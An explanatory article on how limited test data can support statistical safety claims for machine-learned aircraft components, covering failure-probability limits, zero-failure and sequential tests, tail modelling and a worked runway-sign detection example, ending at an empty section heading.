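# Statistical evidence for the safety of machine-learned aircraft systems when test data are limited

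## What must be shown before a learned system may fly

A machine-learned component is the part of an aircraft system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data, together with the processing around it. Examples include a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and one that reads airport signs while the aircraft taxis. Before such a component enters service, its developer must convince an airworthiness authority that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Civil aviation sets numerical limits on how often failures may occur, and the limits for the most severe failures are extremely low. However, the developer's evidence at the safety review usually comes from a few dozen flights, one test data set and a simulator.

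Most of the difficulty comes from the gap between those numbers and that evidence, and some comes from an older decision about software, which aviation accepts without a failure probability.

### Severity and permitted probability

In a civil safety assessment, engineers list the ways each function can fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it, and assign it a severity class. The class sets the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of that failure, usually per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the scale for large aeroplanes. Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of times they expect the failure over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

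A minor failure may happen one or more times to each aeroplane during its life. A major failure should not happen to every aeroplane, but may happen several times across the fleet. A hazardous failure is expected only a few times in the life of the whole fleet, and a catastrophic failure is not expected at all.

In a 2011 circular for small aeroplanes, the FAA classified cockpit displays by what happens when a pilot flying on instruments loses them completely. The circular's examples concern light single-engine aeroplanes, for which the FAA set looser limits, so the table gives both sets of figures.

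| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour, large aeroplane | Limit per flight hour, light single-engine aeroplane | Example: total loss of the display of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Radio altitude |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Heading |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | Altitude |
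| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | Attitude (pitch and roll) |

These figures are orders of magnitude. For a large aeroplane, the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the catastrophic limit, and it requires no calculation for minor failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same two end points of the scale, one in a thousand and one in a billion, for the European regulator's special condition on vertical take-off aircraft, with the stricter figure applying to what the regulator calls Category Enhanced.

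In the light-aeroplane examples, losing the altitude display entirely is classed as hazardous, but displaying a misleading altitude without warning is classed as catastrophic. This difference matters for learned components because a neural network that has misread an image normally still produces an answer.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple calculation that the British authority made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. The FAA later made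 the same calculation for light aeroplanes, starting from a worse accident record and only ten such conditions, and arrived at one in a million.

The limit is therefore a rough accident rate divided by a round-number guess. The FAA does not treat it as an accident forecast, and meeting it is not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur. A separate rule also requires that no single failure, however improbable, lead to catastrophe.

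Engineers cannot confirm by flight testing that a failure occurs only once in a billion flight hours, because one aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log that many. For hardware, they instead multiply the probabilities of separate failures. An FAA example combines a hidden fault, present with a probability of one in a thousand, with a second failure that occurs about once in a million flight hours, for a combined rate of about one in a billion flight hours. Bench tests and service records can at least roughly support each of the two figures, but no test could directly confirm the combined rate. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

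### Why software has no failure rate

Multiplying failure rates requires a rate for each component, and conventional software does not have one. Pumps wear out, and their failure rate can be estimated by observing enough of them. Software does not wear out, so a mistake in a program is present from the first flight, exists in every copy, and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself one.

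Engineers can find the errors in simple equipment by testing everything it can do. They cannot do this with complex equipment, either because nobody can list all its states or because there are too many tests to run. The accepted substitute is development assurance, which means gaining confidence in software or hardware from the rigour of the process that produced it. Development assurance does not assign a probability of failure. Developers write down what the software must do, link every function to a written requirement, test each requirement, check how the software responds to bad inputs and broken equipment, and keep records that an authority can inspect.

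The severity of a failure determines how rigorously the software must be developed. For the main systems of commuter aeroplanes, the largest class in its 2011 circular, the FAA matched minor failures to assurance level D, major to C, hazardous to B and catastrophic to A. Where a failure would be catastrophic, the hardware engineer must therefore give the authority a probability, while the software engineer must show that a level A process was followed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Pai (2025), a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that the omission of probability for software is deliberate and that engineers by convention leave software errors out of the fault tree, the diagram in which they combine the probabilities of component failures.

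Nobody can say from this how often level A software fails. The arrangement is based on experience. The FAA judges that fail-safe design, probability figures and engineering judgement have together produced acceptable safety in service.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

The arrangement also assumes that someone wrote the behaviour down. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other mostly French organisations, identifies two ways in which learned components differ from conventional programs. Their behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions, and the learning process involves chance. In a conventional program, an inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but no line in a neural network corresponds to recognising a sign in the rain. The training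 data are also only a sample of the inputs that the component will meet, so some of its errors come from what the sample happened to contain.

Calling a learned system "stochastic" can mislead, because chance enters during training. Once training ends, developers can freeze the network. A frozen network is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, whether or not that answer is correct. This raises the question of what a failure probability could mean for such a network.

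Pai's answer is that the chance comes from the inputs the network receives. In his example, an emergency braking system uses a camera to watch for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and a network decides whether each image contains one. If the network misses faded signs in low sun, it will miss them every time, but a taxiing aircraft will encounter them only some of the time. The network's failure probability is the total frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong. This probability would rise if the aircraft moved to airports with older signs, even if the network stayed the same.

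The same logic seems to apply to conventional software, which is also deterministic and also wrong on some inputs, but engineers expect different things of it. They correct the errors they find in a conventional program and release it believing that no known dangerous error remains. With a learned component, they accept beforehand that some errors will remain, without knowing on which inputs. In Pai's example, the requirement allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. No one would write such a requirement for an altitude calculation. The safety assessment has to account for an error rate that the developer has planned for, so Pai puts the learned component into the fault tree beside the hardware. He expects authorities to require both an assurance level and a safety objective for it.

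However, hardware methods only partly apply to learned systems. Engineers usually make a catastrophic failure improbable by duplicating components, but two copies of a frozen network make the same mistake when they receive the same image. Under the FAA's definition this is a single failure, and a single failure must not lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is.

One overall accuracy figure is not enough either, because each kind of mistake has its own safety objective and the developer needs evidence about each. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed a learned system that uses electrical behaviour to identify whatever device a technician has connected to an aircraft's computers, and then operates that device. Their test case was lamps. Reporting a healthy lamp as broken is a minor failure, because it leads to early maintenance. Reporting a broken lamp as healthy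 is a major failure. Recognising nothing is hazardous if the lamps are the emergency lighting. Mistaking another device for a lamp and driving it is catastrophic, because it may cause a fire.

### The terms of a statistical claim

Suppose a team flies thirty landing approaches with a learned component and none of them fails. The observed failure rate is zero, but the team should not take that as the true rate. A component that fails on one approach in fifty would complete thirty approaches without a failure a little more than half the time. One that fails on one approach in ten would do so only about 4% of the time. Thirty approaches without a failure are therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in ten, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in fifty.

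A confidence bound turns that reasoning into a numerical limit computed from the test results. From its thirty clean approaches, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in ten. People confuse the two numbers in this claim. One in ten describes the component, while the 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If many teams ran such campaigns and computed their bounds the same way, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. This does not mean that this component has a 95% chance of being safe. The same thirty approaches also support a tighter limit at lower confidence or a looser limit at higher confidence.

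All of this assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. Thirty approaches to one runway on one clear morning are hardly independent. If the component handles the first, it will probably handle the rest, so the thirty approaches provide much less information than thirty independent trials would.

Independence in turn depends on the unit of test, which is what the team counts as one trial: an image, an encounter, a flight or an hour. For example, the safety objective for Pai's braking system is no more than one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. During each operation the network examines twelve images of the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in one image in ten and the system still meets its objective. But the twelve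 images are consecutive views of one scene from one camera. In the worst case, whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all twelve, and the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence to set the requirement but rules out that assumption for checking whether the finished component meets it.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as their number. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For a sign reader, it might cover certain airports, a range of light and weather, and taxi speeds up to some maximum. Test results guarantee nothing outside that domain, so the rest of the system must keep outside inputs away from the component. Pai argues that the domain should also include abnormal and extreme inputs, because a network that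 breaks down when an image is slightly disturbed usually had an inadequate description of its operating conditions.

Inside the domain, the team needs representative test data, in which conditions occur in the same proportions as in real operation. A frozen network's failure probability depends on how often it encounters each condition. If low sun accounts for a tenth of real taxiing but a hundredth of the test images, the measured error rate gives low sun too little weight. Collecting more images in the same proportions will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

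The last term, distributional assumption, means an assumption about the shape of the spread of results. Suppose a learned landing system touches down within a few metres of its aiming point on all forty test landings. By counting failures, the team learns only that there were none. If it assumes that touchdown errors follow a normal curve, it can fit the curve to the size of every error and estimate how rarely a landing would fall short of the runway. This uses far more of the information in the forty landings, but the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the team has no landings. Pai's estimate of how many test images he needs makes no such assumption, and he describes the result as a pessimistic worst case. Other methods would need fewer images, as long as their assumptions were true.

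### Why the data are scarce

More flights would reduce most of these problems, but a test team cannot simply fly more. Every sortie requires an aircraft, a crew, fuel, maintenance, and airspace or a test range, and many sorties yield only one usable trial. The aircraft and the range are available for a limited period, and bad weather or a technical fault can use up that time.

The conditions that matter most are hard to test. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the situations that may affect a learned model's behaviour. A team cannot schedule a rare crosswind, and a test campaign of ordinary length may never meet one. Other conditions can be arranged but are too dangerous to repeat often. A collision-avoidance system has to work when two aircraft are about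 to collide, and no responsible test director will create that situation with people on board enough times to estimate a failure rate.

The software also changes between flights. When something fails during certification flying, the FAA expects the applicant to find the root cause and correct it. This is plainly right for safety, but it complicates the statistics because the earlier flights tested the old version of the component. Engineers can often show that a correction to a conventional program doesn't affect the rest of it. Retraining a network, however, can change its output on any input, including those it used to handle well, so twenty flights before retraining and twenty after may not amount to forty tests of the same system.

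Long before learned components came up, the FAA stated in the 2011 circular that probability values do not belong in a typical certification flight test because the sample is too small. This is true even for minor failures, which have the loosest limit. A component that suffers a minor failure once every hundred hours, ten times the permitted rate, will complete forty one-hour flights without a failure about two times in three. For catastrophic failures, where the limit is one in a billion, forty hours provide almost no evidence that a component complies.

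When a new kind of system lacks adequate data, the FAA recommends building extra caution into the analysis or design, and it lets applicants relax some of that caution as they gain service experience. This advice is reasonable, but it does not specify how much caution is enough or how much evidence the completed flights provide. A test team still needs to know what it can claim from such limited evidence, and with what confidence.

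## What a small number of tests can prove

Thirty landing approaches without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below one in ten. The short calculation behind that limit also gives the number of trials or flight hours a team would need to support any other claim.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. In a zero-failure test, it passes only if it completes a fixed number of trials without failing. The team picks that number so that a component with failure probability p, or a worse one, would pass with probability no greater than α (alpha). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and taking natural logarithms gives

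n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of one in ten, this comes to 28.4, so the team needs 29 successes in a row. It needs 299 for a probability of one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln(0.05) is approximately −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After n trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. For thirty approaches, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

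Pai's braking system is allowed to miss at most one "No Entry" sign in 5,000 taxi operations. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 15,000 operations without a miss, far more than a test campaign can provide, even though the limit is modest by aviation standards.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good components. A component that fails on 1% of trials, well below the 10% rate the team wants to rule out, has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. A team can reduce the risk of rejecting such a component by deciding beforehand to allow a failure and run more trials. It can claim the same 90% reliability at 95% confidence from 46 trials with at most one failure, or from 61 with at most two.

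### Hours without a failure

For equipment that works continuously, engineers count hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−rate × T). Setting this equal to α gives

T = −ln(α) / rate

At 95% confidence the numerator is again about 3.0. If the team allows one failure, it must also count the chance of exactly one failure, which raises the numerator to about 4.7. Allowing two failures raises it to about 6.3.

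| Limit to show, per flight hour | Hours with no failure | Hours with one failure | Hours with two failures | One aircraft flying day and night, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 340,000 years |

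The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 contains the same arithmetic in an advisory annex. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table, which gives 3 billion hours at 95% confidence for the strictest class of continuously operating system.

A determined manufacturer could reach the figure in the top row, and a large fleet could reach the one in the second row after some years in service, but nobody can reach the one in the bottom row before certification.

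### Two arguments from 1993

In 1993, two pairs of researchers studying conventional software each concluded that no known method could avoid these hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, give a conventional program a failure rate because its inputs vary, which is also why Pai gives one to a frozen network. Their example is a system allowed a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The first failure would take on average 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with ten thousand.

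Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models. Developers test a program until it fails, correct the fault, test again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict the rate after the last correction. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to experimental data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

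Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about 16 months. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

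The remaining hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

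The system's failure rate therefore depends on how often two versions fail on the same input. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so joint failures cannot be more frequent than system failures. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers must show that each pair of versions fails together less than once in a billion hours, which takes as much testing as before. A shorter test can mislead them. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would claim a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

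Experiments had already given reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Redundancy can still improve reliability. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Hatton, in which three versions with a majority vote were on average five to nine times more reliable than one. But this is far less than the factor of thousands calculated by assuming independence.

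Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why independently written versions of a program may still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too. The explanation probably applies equally to networks trained by separate teams, since a faded sign in low sun is hard for all of them.

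Their own argument starts from the position that software should have numerical limits, like everything else on the aircraft. They also defend the limit of one failure in a billion hours, which gives a fleet of a thousand aircraft roughly a 10% chance of such a failure in thirty years. They then work through the kinds of evidence a developer might have.

Correcting faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often get removed first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 time units after about 6,400 units of testing and 1,054 after about 74,000. The ratio of testing time to estimated mean time to failure rose from 22 to 70.

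A long run without failure supports only a claim about a future run of similar length. Under a prior that represents near-ignorance, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds, after a 1,000-hour test, that the program will run for a million hours without failing must have held nearly the same belief before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer needed a prior probability of 46% that the program would last that long.

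A good record of past projects is similarly weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded every time in n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Combining this record with a long failure-free test improves the result, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on proving it by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that no one has to claim such reliability for the software. They cite a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

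### How far the arguments reach

The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing, and it changes over time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, though readers often took the 1993 papers to have done so. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was then whether the simulated environment and the automatic check on each answer were correct.

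Their central conclusion still holds, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extends it to self-driving cars. The paper recommends statistical assessment for critical systems with machine-learned components, as long as the requirements are not extreme.

The current dispute is about modest claims. Daniels and Tudor object to treating software runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same failure probability each time. They imagine one program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, after 65,535 perfect runs, and another that mishandles 29 February. The second program could run from March 2016 for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour.

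*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replied that these examples break the model's conditions of use. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) called the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper test would have covered all the dates on which the program will run. It also cited the computer that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which engineers eventually showed by statistical testing to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. This rate was sufficient because other protections stood behind the computer. Earlier, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in all of them.

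The replies are right about the model. However, a team can sample every date only if it knows that dates matter, and with a learned component it may not know which features of the scene matter. Counter overflow is less of a threat, because a frozen network that processes each image independently has no memory to overflow, though the tracking and filtering software around it usually does.

### Fixing and testing again

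None of these bounds holds as stated if a component fails on the twelfth landing, the engineers correct something, and the count starts again.

A component that fails on 10% of landings has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 in a row, which is why 29 successes show 90% reliability at 95% confidence. If a team gets up to five attempts and none of its corrections help, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^5, or about 21%. The last 29 landings look the same as those of a team that passed first time, but the method is wrong about four times as often as its stated confidence allows. Failed attempts tend to end early, so the testing takes only about 43 landings on average, which is ordinary for a test campaign.

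Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours, one without a failure and the other with ten failures that its developers corrected. Neither program has any known faults, but only the second should be expected to fail in the next 10,000 hours.

A team can distort the result even when there is no visible failed attempt. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already calibrated to pass the zero-failure test. If the developer of a runway detector adjusts its detection threshold on the same landings that later count as the test, the lack of failures is partly due to that adjustment.

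*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers the testing of a nuclear reactor's protection system. The target was a failure rate of at most one in a thousand demands, with 99% confidence, which by the paper's calculation requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the system fails during testing, the obvious rule is to correct the fault and require another 4,602 failure-free demands. This rule ignores the evidence an early failure gives that the system may be unreliable, though it seems strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes.

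Their alternative updates a prior belief with every result, and requires 6,635 demands in total after one failure and 8,402 after two. If the system fails on demand 1,000, it must complete 5,635 more without failure, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more. The rule does not account for the possibility that a correction makes the system worse, which is the central worry when a network is retrained. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned in 1993 that the harm from a bad correction has no upper limit, and that only a long run without failure afterwards can rule it out.

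A simpler precaution is to treat each version as a new component and divide the permitted error among the attempts. A team that allows itself five attempts can give each an error of 1% instead of 5%. This raises the pass mark from 29 successes in a row to 44, and a component that fails on 10% of landings then has just under a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five attempts. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) builds on this idea by giving each successive version of a controller its own error level and testing it on data not used in its training.

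### Tests that allow repeated looks

Even without any corrections, deciding whether to continue after seeing the results changes the error. Suppose a team would accept a component after 29 landings without a failure, but after one failure would extend the campaign to 46 landings and accept the component if there were no second failure. Each rule alone has an error below 5%. Together they pass a component that fails 10% of the time in about 7% of campaigns, because it has two chances to pass. If the team keeps extending the campaign in this way, such a component will eventually pass.

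A sequential test removes this problem. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the formal requirement that the probability of ever reaching a false conclusion must stay below α, however long the test runs and whatever the reason for stopping. The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests during the Second World War.

One test works like a bet. The team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.089 after each clean landing and by 0.2 after each failure, and accepts the component if the score ever reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result if the component fails 2% of the time, divided by its probability if the component fails 10% of the time (0.98/0.90 and 0.02/0.10). If the true failure probability is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game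 with one coin has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty, so such a component has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the team checks the score after every landing.

The increase in testing is small. A component with no failures passes after 36 landings instead of 29, and each failure adds about 19 more. Cruder methods require many more landings. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the internals of neural networks, uses a simple rule that divides the permitted error among the observations, with a share proportional to 1/n² for the nth. After thirty landings without a failure, its formula still gives an upper bound of about 43% on the failure probability.

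The betting score also gives some protection when corrections don't work. If the team keeps the score running through every change, and every version fails at least 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong pass over the whole campaign is no more than 5%, compared with 21% if the team restarts the score after each change. This guarantee doesn't hold if an early version was good and retraining made it worse, because the new version inherits the score built up by the better one. In that case, the team has to reset the score and divide up the allowed error as before.

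In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the next trial brings a new kind of failure. Known failures do not count against the system, because the developer has dealt with them or has a plan for when they recur. The bound holds whenever the developer decides to stop testing. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not on aircraft. It suits a team that adds safeguards around an unchanged component, such as a rule to discard images when the sun is within a few degrees of the runway. Retraining would change the component, and so change which failures remain to be found.

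### What a measurement adds to a count

Certification rules for automatic landing set limits on where aircraft touch down. Measured touchdown positions can support a stronger claim than a count of successes. Suppose the runway begins 300 metres before the aiming point, and thirty landings scatter evenly around that point with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The worst is 100 metres short, so all thirty reach the runway. From the count alone, we can conclude only that at least 90% of landings reach the runway.

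If the team assumes nothing about the shape of the scatter, it can use the worst landing as a limit, which statisticians call a distribution-free tolerance bound. The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure test. If a given distance covered only 90% of landings, all thirty would fall within it 4% of the time. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future landings will be less than 100 metres short. The same claim about 99.9% of landings would require 2,995 of them.

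The team can claim much more from the same data if it assumes a distribution. If touchdown errors follow a normal curve, 99.9% of them fall below the average plus 3.1 standard deviations. The team has only estimates of the average and standard deviation, so it must allow for errors in both. For thirty landings at 95% confidence, this means using about 4.0 standard deviations instead of 3.1. The team can then claim that 99.9% of landings will be less than about 200 metres short. Without the assumption, a claim this strong would require about a hundred times as many flights.

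The formula places no limit on how far the team can extrapolate. The start of the runway is six standard deviations from the mean, and under a normal curve one landing in a billion would fall beyond that point. After allowing for estimation error, the team could claim with 95% confidence that at most about two landings in a million would do so. To support the same claim by counting successes, the team would have needed about 1.5 million landings.

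### When the tail is heavier than the curve

These claims depend on the tail of the distribution, so a rare problem can make them false. Suppose that 99 landings in 100 scatter with a standard deviation of 50 metres, as before, but that in the hundredth the system misreads the runway markings or meets a strong gust, and the standard deviation rises to 250 metres. About one landing in 870 would then fall short of the runway, so the claim of two in a million would be too low by a factor of more than 500. The cautious claim would also be wrong, because about one landing in 470 would be more than 200 metres short, rather than one in a thousand.

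Checking the data for normality would not reliably reveal the problem. A sample of thirty landings has a 74% chance of including no unusual ones, in which case the measurements follow a normal curve. Daniels and Tudor cite the same error in finance, where models based on the normal curve underestimated how often extreme price changes occur.

Extreme value theory replaces the assumption about the whole curve with one about its far end. Analysts choose a high threshold and study only the errors beyond it. For nearly all the distributions in common use, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approaches a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an error which has passed the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

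(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the tail decays exponentially. When it is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme errors are much more common. When it is negative, there is a largest possible error. The team estimates ξ from the data instead of assuming a normal tail. It still has to assume that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold, that the landings are independent, and that whatever causes the worst errors in service was also present in the tests.

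The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a team has 3,000 landings, of which 5% are more than 80 metres short, and σ is 20 metres. If ξ is zero, about one landing in 1.2 million misses the runway. If ξ is 0.1, about one in 33,000 does. If ξ is −0.1, no landing can be more than 280 metres short, so none misses. The 150 landings more than 80 metres short give an estimate of ξ with a standard error of about 0.08, so the data can hardly distinguish between these three cases. Thirty landings would include only one or two that were more than 80 metres short, too few to estimate ξ at all.

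## Evidence from test data sets

A camera taking ten images a second records 18,000 images over thirty one-minute landing approaches. If every image were an independent trial and the network made no mistakes, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than one image in 6,000. If each approach counted as a single trial, the team could claim only that the network fails on fewer than one approach in ten. The more alike the images from each approach are, the more appropriate the second limit is.

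Pai's taxi example goes all the way from a safety objective to a number of test images, so it shows what each step assumes.

### From a missed sign to a missed image

The crew should see the "No Entry" sign without Pai's braking system, so the system's warning to them is a second layer of protection, and losing it is a minor failure. The fault tree allows the learned component to miss four signs in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this rate, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two such signs. The resulting safety objective is one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

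The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At that speed, it covers about 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. Detection starts 85 metres from the sign, so about 19 metres remain, which the aircraft crosses in 1.2 seconds. The network processes twelve images in that time.

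Since the system needs six detections to confirm the sign, it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent and p is the same for all of them, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are missed. When p is 0.124, the sum equals the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁵. By counting detections, a system whose network misses the sign in one image out of ten misses only one sign in 20,000.

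The choice of formula affects how often the network is allowed to miss the sign, a limit set before testing. An earlier analysis of the same braking system used a Poisson distribution, an approximation suited to rare events, and allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images if five detections were enough to confirm the sign. Under the binomial formula above, that design would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

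Pai considers only misses and leaves false alarms for later work. He acknowledges that omitting false alarms makes his requirements too optimistic.

### How many images, or how many signs

The developer now has a requirement of one miss in ten images and a test data set on which to measure the miss rate. The true rate may be higher than the measured one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. For n independent images from a representative source,

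P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the developer will accept. If the right-hand side may be no greater than δ (delta), rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and sets δ to 0.001. The numerator is then 7.60 and the denominator 0.000288, so the developer needs 26,393 independent images. If the network misses the sign in at most 10% of them, the developer can claim with 99.9% confidence that the true rate is below 11.2%. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images.

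Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with a fixed range, so it allows for more variance than hit-or-miss results can have when the miss rate is near 10%. An exact binomial calculation uses the fact that each image is either a hit or a miss. The developer looks for the smallest test in which a network at the limit has a probability of at most δ of seeming to meet the 10% requirement. The developer can also count missed signs over whole taxi operations instead of image by image.

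| What the team counts | Result needed | Claim | Confidence | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Hoeffding | 10% missed | True rate below 11.2% | 99.9% | 26,393 |
| Images, exact binomial | 10% missed | True rate below 11.2% | 99.9% | About 6,500 |
| Images, exact binomial | 10% missed | True rate below 12.4% | 99.9% | About 1,750 |
| Images, exact binomial | 10% missed | True rate below 12.4% | 95% | About 540 |
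| Taxi operations | No sign missed | Below one missed sign in 5,000 | 99.9% | About 34,500 |
| Taxi operations | No sign missed | Below one missed sign in 5,000 | 95% | About 15,000 |

At 95% confidence, 540 images seem to provide as much evidence as 15,000 taxi operations. The entire reduction in sample size comes from the formula for seven misses in twelve, which converts a claim about images into a claim about signs. A test of whole operations does not need that formula and requires only that the operations be independent of each other and representative.

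Like any zero-failure test, this test can reject a good component. A system that misses one sign in 20,000 has a slightly better than even chance of failing a test of 15,000 operations.

To be sure that Pai's 26,393 images are independent, the team would have to take each from a different encounter with a sign. It would then need 26,393 encounters, only about 24% fewer than the 34,500 needed to test whole operations at the same confidence.

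### When the twelve images fail together

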